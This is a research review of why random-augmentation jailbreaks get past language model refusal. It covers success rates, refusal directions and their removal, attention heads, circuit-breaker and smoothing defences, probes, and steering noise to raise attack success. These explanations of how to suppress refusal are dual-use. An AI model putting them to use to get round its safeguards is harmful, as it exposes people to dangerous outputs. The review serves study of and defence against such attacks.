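| Model | Average attempt | Same change after one success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2% | 10% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8% | 7% |

On Llama and the larger Qwen model, a random change that has worked once is six to eight times as likely to work as an average one. On Gemma it is only about 1.4 times as likely, so nearly all the variation there comes from sampling. The balance between the two sources evidently depends on the model, so we can't assume that the Claude results apply to other models.

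These figures use the Granite judge's labels, and most of its flags on the smaller Qwen model were wrong. False flags that affect all versions of a request equally would make the random changes seem less important than they are. But noisy labels do not explain all the variation between changes, since a probe can predict much of it from the model's activations before the model writes an answer.

### Evidence for a systematic shift

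None of this rules out a shift, because random changes could vary in their effect and still favour compliance on average. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a reason to expect one. A model learns to read many unusual kinds of text in pretraining, such as encoded messages, but safety training covers a much narrower range. The model may therefore understand a strangely written request without recognising that it should refuse, which the paper calls mismatched generalisation.

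Later results on disguised requests are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of Franco's fixed disguises, so safety training now covers much more unusual text than it did in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues tested translations into rare languages and got mostly useless answers, but the hypothesis doesn't describe a model that hasn't understood the request. Fixed disguises differ from light scrambling, so neither result measures the average effect of random augmentation.

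Biroli's runs at six noise strengths offer a more direct test. If the noise follows a bell curve, the measured success rates can be converted into margins in units of the noise. Stronger noise should then shrink the average margin and the spread between requests by the same factor. A shift equal for all requests should lower the average but not change the spread.

The average margin fell from 3.0 at the weakest noise to 1.7 at the strongest, and the spread fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Both fell by nearly half, as expected from extra noise. But the first increase in strength looks more like a shift, since the average fell from 3.0 to 2.5 while the spread stayed at 0.49.

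I would not put much weight on either pattern.

 

These success rates also come from Granite's labels. If Granite wrongly flags garbled answers at a similar rate for every request, their spread shrinks for reasons unrelated to refusal. The success rate stopped rising at the higher strengths, where the noise destroyed so much of the request that answers began to lose coherence.

Another test for a shift is whether particular changes work on many requests. Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 random combinations of speech changes to every request on two Gemini models. No combination succeeded on more than 4% of requests. They also used several optimisation methods to search for a universal combination, but any gains on the requests used in the search did not carry over to new ones.

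Resending a successful audio file to Gemini 1.5 Flash worked 15% of the time. A regenerated file that sounded identical worked 10% of the time, and adding a polite word at each end of the request cut the rate to 2%. If the augmentations themselves made the model more likely to comply, that effect should have persisted despite such small differences. These results suggest that success depends on how the exact input interacts with the model, which looks like noise to an attacker.

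The researchers found no clear pattern in which changes succeed. Prompting text models with lists of successful and unsuccessful versions revealed no difference between them. For speech, a classifier trained on the sampled changes and a numerical summary of the original audio reached an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the audio summary, it reached 0.68. These scores suggest a weak but probably real pattern. The successful speech changes also clustered somewhat, which the researchers attribute to inputs unlike those in training. These results are compatible with a modest shift for the most unusual inputs.

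Hughes and colleagues combined a deliberate shift with random augmentation by placing a long targeted prefix before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests, and random augmentation alone succeeded on 74% within 6,000 attempts. Together they succeeded on 89%. The threshold model predicts such a gain, but the program also shuffled parts of the prefix, so the combination added some noise as well as the shift.

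### Voting over perturbed copies

If attacks succeed through noise, averaging over several versions of a request should defeat them. Smoothing defences use this idea. The defence makes several randomly perturbed copies of an incoming request, runs the model on each and follows the majority. If each copy complies with probability 0.3, independently of the others, a majority of 11 copies complies with probability

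Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ = 7.8%

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11. At 0.15 per copy, the figure is 0.3%. At 0.6 per copy it is 75%, so voting then helps the attacker. The vote reduces noise but amplifies whatever the typical copy does, and a shift that takes the average past the threshold survives it.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the average is still 0.3, but the model complies with copies of half the successful attacks with probability 0.6 and never complies with copies of the other half. A majority vote then produces compliance in 38% of cases, which is worse than the 30% from using one copy. At temperature 0, where results were all-or-nothing, voting over repeated answers to an identical request would achieve little because the answers would nearly all agree. The defence has to perturb the copies enough to break the attack while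 leaving the request readable.

The best-known version is SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023. On several models, it cut the success rate of an attack based on optimised character strings to below 1%. Changing a few characters often disables those strings. The defence was less effective against attacks written in ordinary sentences, whose meaning survives small changes to the spelling.

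Random augmentation should resemble the fragile strings in this respect, if the speech results carry over to text. But Hughes and colleagues did not test a smoothing defence, and an attacker with thousands of attempts needs only one version for which the model complies with most perturbed copies. A useful experiment would measure, for each request, how often each successful version still works after fresh perturbation. Success rates well below one half would suggest that the attack relied on a lucky input, while rates above one half would show that the request's average had crossed the threshold.

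## Refusal as a specific internal mechanism

The threshold account predicts how often refusal fails, but not which parts of the model produce refusals. Interpretability researchers look for those parts by reading and changing activations while the model runs. Their results bear on three claims.

Three claims about refusal each need their own evidence. Refusal is localised if an identifiable direction or set of components carries the information about whether the model will refuse. That direction or set of components causes refusal if changing it changes whether the model refuses. Attacks work by disabling it if it is less active than usual when they succeed and restoring its activity would bring the refusal back.

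Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a detector that accurately identified harmfulness from a model's activations. Amplifying the direction the detector relied on did not control refusal, but using the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests did.

### Computing, adding and removing a direction

To compute that difference, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position. If μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is

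r = μ − ν

The length of r is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length 1. To add the direction to an activation x, researchers compute

x′ = x + r

and to remove it,

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where x · r̂ measures how far x points along the direction.

Suppose activations had only two entries, and the averages were (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0). Adding r to the harmless average gives (5, 2), the harmful average. Removing the component along r from the harmful average gives (0, 2), which differs from the harmless average because removal sets that component to zero, whatever its value is for harmless requests.

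### One direction in thirteen models

The idea that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a candidate direction for each combination of layer and formatting token after the request. They then chose the candidate that worked best on a small validation set, both when removed and when added.

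Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Removing the direction at every layer sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. On Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on the general knowledge test MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points for the largest model in each family.

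This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but it doesn't show that refusal always depends on it. Without a system prompt, three Llama 2 models with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 61% to 80% of 159 HarmBench requests. With Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, they did so for only 4% to 23%, so they could still avoid harmful answers without the direction. On three Qwen models, the system prompt made little difference. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the models respond differently to system prompts in general, since the content of the prompt alone didn't seem to explain the gap.

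They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be harm or danger instead of refusal itself. They describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find such directions.

Bosco and Srinivasan extended the causal result to models that aren't transformers. State-space models such as Falcon-Mamba have no attention and pass information between tokens through a running state. They fitted a linear map between the activation spaces of two models, used it to carry the refusal direction from one to the other, and removed it there. In six such transfers, this raised attack success about as much as removing the second model's own direction. Removing a random direction carried over by the same map had far less effect. The effect of removing the refusal direction was weaker in some other architectures, including a recurrent model. Still, refusal evidently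 doesn't require attention, so findings about attention heads concern how transformers implement it.

### More than one direction

Averaging over harmful requests always produces a single direction, even if the model uses others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to search for any direction that induces refusal when added and suppresses it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged.

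They found whole cones of such directions. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are perpendicular vectors and no λ is negative. Every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families had working cones of up to five dimensions, although the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions need not be independent mechanisms, because later layers may compute one from the other. Removing one refusal direction often weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, under which removing either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that met it. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once suppressed refusal more effectively, and removing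 four or more worked better than removing the single difference-in-means direction.

That is good evidence against a single direction. However, the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction. The directions may therefore be less distinct than they look.

Directions also differ between kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for categories such as hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as they would if a shared threshold had moved. The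 choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in several categories unrelated to safety. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) likewise suppressed an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, while the model continued to refuse harmful requests.

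These results would fit together if different kinds of evidence fed into a common refusal signal. Strengthening that signal would make the model refuse almost anything, while removing one kind of evidence would stop only the refusals that depend on it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar account, in which the decision to refuse comes first and later layers determine the reason. The paper compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions that the model can't answer, using prompts matched for topic and format. In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

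The overlap was asymmetric, however. A probe trained on safety refusals detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The common signal seems closer to safety refusal than to a neutral decision to decline.

### Directions and dimensions

García-Ferrero and colleagues also report that refusal signals extend over many dimensions of the residual stream. This doesn't add to the evidence against a single direction, because one direction can have nonzero components in thousands of dimensions.

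In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. They kept only the largest entries of the refusal direction, which were 51% to 54% of the entries in four models and accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length. Removing this trimmed direction worked almost as well as removing the full one. They see this as a sign that refusal is concentrated in particular dimensions.

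The concentration is very slight. A vector with entries drawn at random from a bell curve would need about 55% of them to reach 95% of its squared length, so the reported figures are compatible with a direction whose entries are spread about as evenly as chance would produce. In the same work, randomly rotated directions failed to suppress refusal, but this only confirms that the direction matters.

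### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, since the model usually refuses the harmful ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

At the last token of the request itself, the activations for these mistakes grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, and the same request resembled others that the model answered.

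This pattern could also arise if the model changed its assessment of harm between the two positions. To test this, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, worded so that a yes would sound like compliance and a no like refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though it makes a model refuse harmless requests. The refusal direction therefore seems to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of harm.

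A longer post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. This again suggests that several kinds of evidence lead to a more uniform output.

For random augmentation, the separation means that refusal can fail in at least two places. A scrambled request might not register as harmful, or it might register as harmful without triggering a refusal.

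### How compact is the mechanism?

None of this rules out a compact circuit, because a few components could write several directions. Compactness depends on how many components are involved.

Siu and colleagues examined the attention blocks and MLP blocks (which transform each token's vector separately) before the layer at which removing the direction worked best. They removed the direction from every block's output, then restored the blocks one by one for as long as refusal stayed suppressed. Removing the direction from just 10 to 13 blocks, or 28% to 48% of those examined, reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect.

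They call this sparse, and some blocks do matter more than others. But each block contains many attention heads or thousands of neurons, so a third of the blocks is a large part of the model. The signal was also redundant in two of the four models. When the researchers treated only the blocks outside the selected set, the attack success rate was still 35% on Qwen3 4B and 18% on Mistral Small 3.2, compared with 2% to 3% on the other two.

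Searches for individual attention heads that control refusal have given mixed results. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single head or attention layer whose removal selectively turned refusals into coherent harmful answers, though it did not test MLP blocks. In a study of two Llama models, Yin, Han and Li (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, 2026) intervened on eight early heads together, and attack success on requests the model normally refused rose from 0% to over 95%.

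Redundancy could reconcile these findings. If several heads carry the same information, removing one changes little and removing all of them changes a lot. The studies used different models, so this remains a guess.

In some reasoning models, a few attention heads suppress refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from activations and applied it throughout the model's reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. The researchers traced the drop to a small set of heads in the deeper layers. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%, from a starting point of about 32% on JailbreakBench for two of the models.

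Better-aligned reasoning models showed little or no drop, so this is a fault of particular models rather than how refusal normally works. Yin, Leong and colleagues also warn that a model can partly compensate for disabled heads, and that the same heads may serve other tasks.

The number of blocks involved, the redundancy and the failed search for single heads are evidence against a compact circuit. The results from small groups of heads don't contradict this, because a mechanism spread over many components can still have a few that it can't work without. The cones, the category-specific directions and the separate harmfulness signal are evidence only against a single direction.

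### What targeted attacks do to it

Arditi and colleagues offered early evidence that attacks disable the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests in three forms: alone, with a single suffix optimised to suppress the model's refusals, and with a random suffix of the same length.

At the end of the prompt, the model expressed the refusal direction strongly for the plain requests and almost as strongly with the random suffixes. With the optimised suffix, the direction was nearly as weak as for harmless requests. In the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction, the optimised suffix shifted attention from the harmful text to itself, and the heads' contribution fell. The random suffixes had no comparable effect.

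The contrast shows that extra text alone doesn't suppress the direction, but it is only weak evidence about random augmentation, which alters the wording of the request rather than adding a suffix to it. More importantly, the comparison uses averages over 128 requests. If one random suffix in a thousand suppressed the direction completely, the study would probably not have included such a suffix, and the average would hardly have changed if it had.

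Redirected attention doesn't fully explain even targeted attacks. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examined attacks that wrap a harmful request in other text. The wrapper drew attention towards itself whether or not the model complied, so this shift can't explain why some attacks succeed and others fail. Disabling carefully chosen attention heads did reduce compliance, but the paper concludes that the cause is probably a more distributed representation.

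Yin, Han and Li compared refused requests with successful attacks on the same requests, using several kinds of targeted attack, and found that the attacks suppressed only part of the refusal mechanism. Some attention heads in early layers responded to the plain requests but were suppressed under attack, while others in the middle layers stayed active. Only 2% to 3% of roughly 10,000 attack samples met the study's conditions, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, so the finding concerns an unusual set of successful attacks. The researchers also note that suppressing the early heads is enough to bypass refusal but may not be the only way to do so.

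Other attacks seem to work differently. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, while some left the harmfulness signal strong. *HARC* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction before the model writes its first token, and that different classes of attack suppress them in different proportions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of their independent directions. The suffixes succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as removing that direction from the activations.

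There is therefore good evidence that targeted attacks weaken refusal-related activity, but no single component accounts for all of these attacks. Most of this evidence comes from comparing activations, which can't show whether restoring the suppressed activity would restore the refusal.

### Circuit breakers as a test

Defences that act on internal representations provide a different kind of evidence. The circuit-breaker defence disrupts harmful representations or, as Yin, Han and Li describe it, reroutes them towards refusal. Despite its name, it doesn't require anyone to identify a circuit.

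If refusal fails because a representation of harm doesn't trigger it, strengthening the response to that representation should make random augmentation less effective. It did when Hughes and colleagues tested a model defended this way. After 10,000 attempts, the ASR was 52%, compared with 94% on the undefended Llama 3.1 8B, so about eight times as many requests never succeeded. The comparison is slightly unfair because the defended model derives from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

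The defended model's difficulty rankings also correlated unusually weakly with those of other models, at 0.3 to 0.5. Raising every request's margin by the same amount would not have changed the order, so unless the low correlations are an artefact, the defence must have protected some requests more than others.

Ties may have distorted the new ranking, because requests that never succeeded all shared last place, which discards information about nearly half of the defended model's requests. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had about as many ties, and Hughes and colleagues singled out only the circuit-breaking model. A more serious problem is that the defence disrupts harmful answers as the model writes them, so a garbled answer may count as a failed attack even though the model did not refuse. The ranking could therefore partly reflect which answers survive disruption.

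The result supports a mechanism that treats requests differently more than it supports a uniform shift in the threshold. It isn't evidence that the mechanism is compact, and the defence left more than half of the requests open to random changes. Cygnet, which combines circuit breaking with undisclosed defences, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 67% after the researchers adjusted its system prompt.

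### What the account predicts for random changes

If refusal depends on specific components, most random changes to a prompt should leave them working, and the successful changes should be those that happen to interfere with them. In the simplest case, a component either responds to the request or does not. Activity along the refusal direction should then fall into two groups, with successful prompts clearly below the rest. If the failure occurs between recognising harm and refusing, the harmfulness signal should remain strong in the successful prompts.

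Restoring the suspected component's activity should also restore the refusal. Researchers could copy that activity from a version of the prompt that the model refused into its run on a version it answered, then compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere in the model. If only the change to the suspected component brought the refusal back, that would be much stronger evidence of the component's role than a difference in average activations.

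A change that disabled refusal completely should work almost every time someone sends it again. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text versions again, they usually failed, even at temperature 0, so in most cases the change had evidently weakened the mechanism without switching it off. The account can fit this result if the mechanism's components respond by degrees, but that makes it harder to distinguish from a noisy threshold.

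How much a second detector reduces successful jailbreaks depends on whether it relies on different parts of the request from the first. Suppose that either detector can cause a refusal, and that each misses one random version in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same version once in 10,000 attempts. If they rely on the same word and fail together when it is scrambled, both miss one version in 100, the same rate as a single detector.

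## What random changes do inside the model

Studies of refusal directions mostly compare plain requests with targeted attacks. To see how random changes get past refusal, researchers need activations for many altered versions of one request and each version's success rate. Biroli collected both, and the resulting barrier model draws on the threshold and mechanism accounts. A direction in the residual stream separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and randomness in the wording and sampling determines which side an answer ends up on.

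### A fixed barrier and a varying one

The model gives the probability that an augmented request draws a harmful answer as

p = e^(−α − η/T) = e^(−α) × e^(−η/T)

where, as before, α belongs to the request, η to the individual augmentation, and T is the temperature. If α is 1.8 and the temperature is 1, an augmentation with an η of 0 succeeds 17% of the time, and one with an η of 5 succeeds 0.1% of the time.

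The formula comes from the theory of chemical reactions, in which heat helps molecules cross an energy barrier, which corresponds to η here. Biroli compares α to a narrow passage between safe and unsafe answers that heat doesn't widen. The success rate can't exceed e^(−α), no matter how effective the augmentation is or how high the temperature.

For each request, η follows an exponential distribution, so values near zero are the most common and larger ones are steadily rarer. This assumption comes from the physics of glasses, not from anything known about language models. Five numbers then describe a language model under a given attack:

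- the average of α across requests
- the spread of α across requests
- the typical size of η
- how much that typical size differs between requests
- the correlation between the two barriers, which is positive when requests with a high α tend to have a low average η

Across Biroli's combinations of augmentations and answers, the five numbers reproduced the attack success rate with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. Fitting two numbers to each of the 400 requests (800 numbers in total) reduced the error only to 3.4 points.

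The evidence for a cap on the success rate is weaker. The highest rate among 100 augmentations is too noisy to estimate a cap from, so Biroli fitted a gradual decline instead of a sharp cap. The good fit therefore doesn't show that a cap exists.

α depends on the attack as well as the request. On the smaller Qwen model, its average fell from 5.0 under the weakest noise to 1.4 under the strongest. On one set of 100 requests, the average was 2.3 with character edits and 1.7 with noise added to the token vectors.

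### How model families differ

Biroli fitted the five numbers to four models that were trained to refuse and one that wasn't, a base version of Qwen2.5 7B. The table describes a typical request at temperature 1.

| Model | α | Cap on the success rate, e^(−α) | Average η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.56 | 57% | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.14 | 12% | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 16% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 63% | 7.2 |
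| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 7% | 0.4 |

Post-training raised both barriers on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama and Gemma have similar average success rates, but the rates vary much more between augmentations on Llama. Half of all augmentations succeed less than 0.5% of the time on Llama, while the most effective could succeed 63% of the time. On Gemma, half succeed more than 5% of the time and none more than 7%. This explains why one success predicts another much better on Llama than on Gemma.

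Biroli notes that the two developers used different alignment methods, but leaves open whether that explains the difference. Comparing the two models can't show whether it does, because they also differ in data, architecture and size.

Gemma's low η could simply be the result of the judge wrongly flagging about 5% of answers, whatever the augmentation. The Granite judge, whose labels these figures use, wrongly flagged almost 4% of safe answers from the smaller Qwen model. Switching to the HarmBench judge's labels raised that model's average α from 1.8 to 4.7, a larger change than any difference between the instruct models in the table. Biroli used the HarmBench judge only on the two Qwen instruct models, so this explanation for Gemma remains untested.

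Llama's figures may also depend heavily on the chosen strength of the noise. Biroli tuned the strength separately for each model so that a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts. On the smaller Qwen model, α stayed between 1.4 and 1.8 at the four strengths that met this condition. On Llama, increasing the noise by less than a third raised the typical success rate from 0 to 18%.

### Predicting which augmentations succeed

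If η belongs to the augmentation, it should be predictable from the model's activations before the model writes anything. Biroli trained a linear probe on the residual stream at the prompt's last token. The probe predicted how far each augmentation's success rate was above or below the average for its request, so information about which requests are easy didn't help. Biroli tested it on requests left out of its training.

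In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the request's average. Each measured success rate comes from a limited number of answers, so even a perfect probe would score below 1. The third column estimates the highest R² possible.

| Model | Held-out R² | Highest possible R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 29 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.70 | 0.96 | 23 of 28 |
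| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.67 | 0.90 | 31 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.40 | 0.61 | 26 of 28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.19 | 0.44 | 35 of 42 |

In three of the four instruct models, a probe on activations at the end of the prompt predicts most of the difference between augmentations that get past refusal and those that don't. On Gemma, the difference is smaller, and the probe predicts less than half of it.

At the embedding layer, before any processing, R² was zero in every model. The noise changed only the request's tokens, and the last token usually belongs to the fixed formatting after the request. If it did here, its embedding was the same for every augmentation, so R² had to be zero. In that case, the result doesn't support Biroli's conclusion that the probe doesn't rely on the words themselves.

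The rise in R² through the layers is more informative. On the smaller Qwen model, R² climbed gradually, from 0.24 at layer 4 to 0.41 at layer 20 and 0.67 at layer 31. On Llama, it doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 between layers 12 and 16. In all five models, R² peaked at 80% to 95% of the depth.

The probe may partly detect how badly the noise has damaged the request, because it worked fairly well even on the base model, which has had no refusal training. There it captured about two thirds of the variation that any probe could explain. The probe was also trained on Granite's unreliable labels, so it predicts what Granite flags.

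### Pushing the activations

A probe can predict success from activations that don't cause it. To test for causation, Biroli shifted the activations at layer 30 of the smaller Qwen model along the probe's direction, along a "safety direction", or along random directions as a control. The safety direction is the average difference between the activations of unsafe and safe answers to the same augmented request. The test used 30 requests, four augmentations of each and 64 answers per condition.

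The table shows how often Granite flagged an answer after a push to the prompt's activations. Each push was about half as long as the last token's activation.

| Direction | Push towards safe answers | No push | Push towards unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2.5% | 6.1% | 15.6% |
| Safety | 4.2% | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| Random (either way) | 7.1% | 6.1% | 6.6% |

Pushing the answer's tokens as well increased both effects, and success rates reached 25%. Under the HarmBench judge's labels, the probe's direction still had an effect when Biroli pushed only the prompt, but the safety direction had no clear effect unless the push continued through the answer. The safety direction may therefore act more on the text the model is writing than on its initial decision to refuse.

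Biroli fitted a straight line to the results of the random pushes and found a slope near zero. But the slope would also be near zero if pushes in opposite directions had the same effect. When the pushes covered the answer too, large random ones raised the success rate from 6.1% to 8.9% in one direction and 8.2% in the other. Large random pushes may therefore weaken refusal slightly.

Clearer evidence of this comes from earlier layers. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to every token at the middle layer of several models, with no sampling noise. The models had refused all 100 test requests before the change. With a random direction added, Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, and people agreed with 94% of its verdicts that an answer was harmful.

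In a test on one request, random pushes worked far less well at late layers, where Biroli applied them, so the two results are compatible. Korznikov and colleagues also found that interpretable directions that broke refusal hardly overlapped with a known refusal direction, and they suggest that such pushes interfere with the processing that produces refusal rather than suppressing a refusal signal that has already formed. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues also report that small internal perturbations can lead aligned models to give unsafe answers.

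### Steering the noise

The pushes in the table were far larger than the changes random augmentation causes along the probe's direction. Between augmentations of one request, the activation varied along that direction with a standard deviation of 1.9, while its total length was about 130. An augmentation one standard deviation higher on the probe had a log p 1.03 higher, meaning it was 2.8 times as likely to succeed. If augmentations changed the outcome by moving the activation along the probe's direction, pushing it by 1.9 in that direction should have had the same effect, but this raised log p by only 0.03, a relative increase of about 3% in the success rate.

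Biroli then shifted the noise in an ordinary augmentation towards values that raise the probe's reading, keeping the noise's overall size the same. A shift of one standard deviation raised the success rate from 5.6% to 16.4%, and the opposite shift lowered it to 2.2%. Random shifts of two and four standard deviations left the rate at 5.9% and 5.8%. For small shifts, log p changed by 0.93 per standard deviation of the probe's reading, close to the expected 1.03.

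Steered noise works much better than a push, probably because it changes more of the model's state. Suppose an augmentation moves ten activations together, and the model's decision depends equally on all ten. A probe could predict the decision from just one of them, even though changing only that one would have a tenth of the effect. The noise also alters earlier layers and other tokens, and later attention heads can draw on those tokens directly.

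An intervention of roughly natural size can change refusal when it reproduces more of the natural shift in activations. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured the average shift when inserted text makes a model refuse more often. Subtracting 1.5 times that shift before the answer began undid 41% to 92% of the added refusal in eight models. Shifts of the same size in random directions had almost no effect. This intervention used the average shift, whereas Biroli's probe used the direction that best predicted success. The results may also differ because inserted wording changes a request's meaning, while noise is not supposed to.

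The steering experiment also tests the barrier formula. If steering changes only η, its effect on log p should be inversely proportional to temperature. The effect was 0.93 at temperature 1, so the formula predicts 1.86 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at 1.5. Biroli measured 1.25 and 0.75. The effect shrank as temperature rose, but less than predicted.

The strongest steering raised the success rate to 38%, well above the 16% cap for a typical request on this model. These 30 requests may have had unusually high caps. If not, either steering also lowered α or there is no firm cap.

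Under the HarmBench judge's labels, the same strong steering raised the success rate only from 0.7% to 1.8%, about two and a half times, while Granite's flags increased nearly sevenfold. Most of the extra answers that Granite flagged were probably not harmful, though they may still have been failures to refuse. The random control was also less reassuring under HarmBench's labels. One set of random shifts appeared to lower log p by 0.42, with a confidence interval that just reached zero.

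Biroli also left out a few cases in which the last token's activation grew to more than twenty times its usual length. In those cases Granite flagged 65% of answers and HarmBench flagged 0.4%, so most of Granite's flags are presumably errors. Excluding these cases is reasonable, but if they are included, Granite's average no longer shows the decrease from steering towards safe answers.

### What changes to spelling do

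Most of Biroli's augmentations add noise to token vectors, so no user could type them. Spelling changes affect a model differently because they can replace a word's tokens or split the word into unfamiliar pieces.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured how ordinary typing errors change activations in three open models. A single wrong letter rotated the activation at the altered token by 43° to 56° on average but left its length about the same. The effect fell to less than 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. On Llama 3.1 8B, an error ten tokens before the end of the user's message rotated the final activation by 4.7°, compared with 34.6° between two different prompts.

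Rotating the activation by even a few degrees could affect refusal. On the smaller Qwen model, one standard deviation along the probe's direction is a rotation of less than 1° and is associated with a nearly threefold difference in jailbreak success. But a typing error need not rotate the activation in a direction that affects refusal, which may be why most errors change nothing.

David and colleagues also compared answers to harmful requests with and without errors, at temperature 0. The decision flipped in 27 of 294 pairs, 12 towards refusal and 15 towards compliance. The flips towards compliance came mostly from requests with errors in about half their words. The nearly even split looks more like noise than a shift towards compliance. But they don't report how many of the original requests the models refused, and a request can flip towards refusal only if the model answered the original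 version.

Some changes to the input have a systematic effect. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Korean typing errors moved activations in a consistent direction, whether or not the model answered correctly. That work concerns accuracy, not refusal. In *Mind the Inconspicuous*, Yu, Luo and colleagues found that additions with no content moved both harmful and harmless requests closer to the boundary between refusing and answering. Random augmentation could cause a similar shift as well as adding noise.

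Two studies of deliberate misspelling locate the failure in the later layers. In *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain English, then applied them to misspelt versions mixed with Hindi. On Llama 3 8B, the probes were about 99% accurate between layers 7 and 17 of 32 but no better than chance from layer 24. The middle layers therefore still represented the harm, but the later layers may have lost that information or encoded it in a form the probes couldn't detect.

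Aswal and Jaiswal then retrained only the later layers so that the model processed and answered misspelt requests as it did plain ones. Attack success fell from 46% to 22%. The probes also recovered, but that was almost guaranteed because the training directly rewarded similar activations. The fall in attack success is better evidence that the later layers contribute to the failure.

Li, Liu and Wu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, reached a similar conclusion by copying activations between runs of the model. In five open models, they traced the disrupted signal to roughly the last 30% of layers. They optimised their attack to break up the words that trigger refusal. It removed the opening refusal on 80% to 100% of requests the models normally refused, but only 48% of those removals led to harmful answers.

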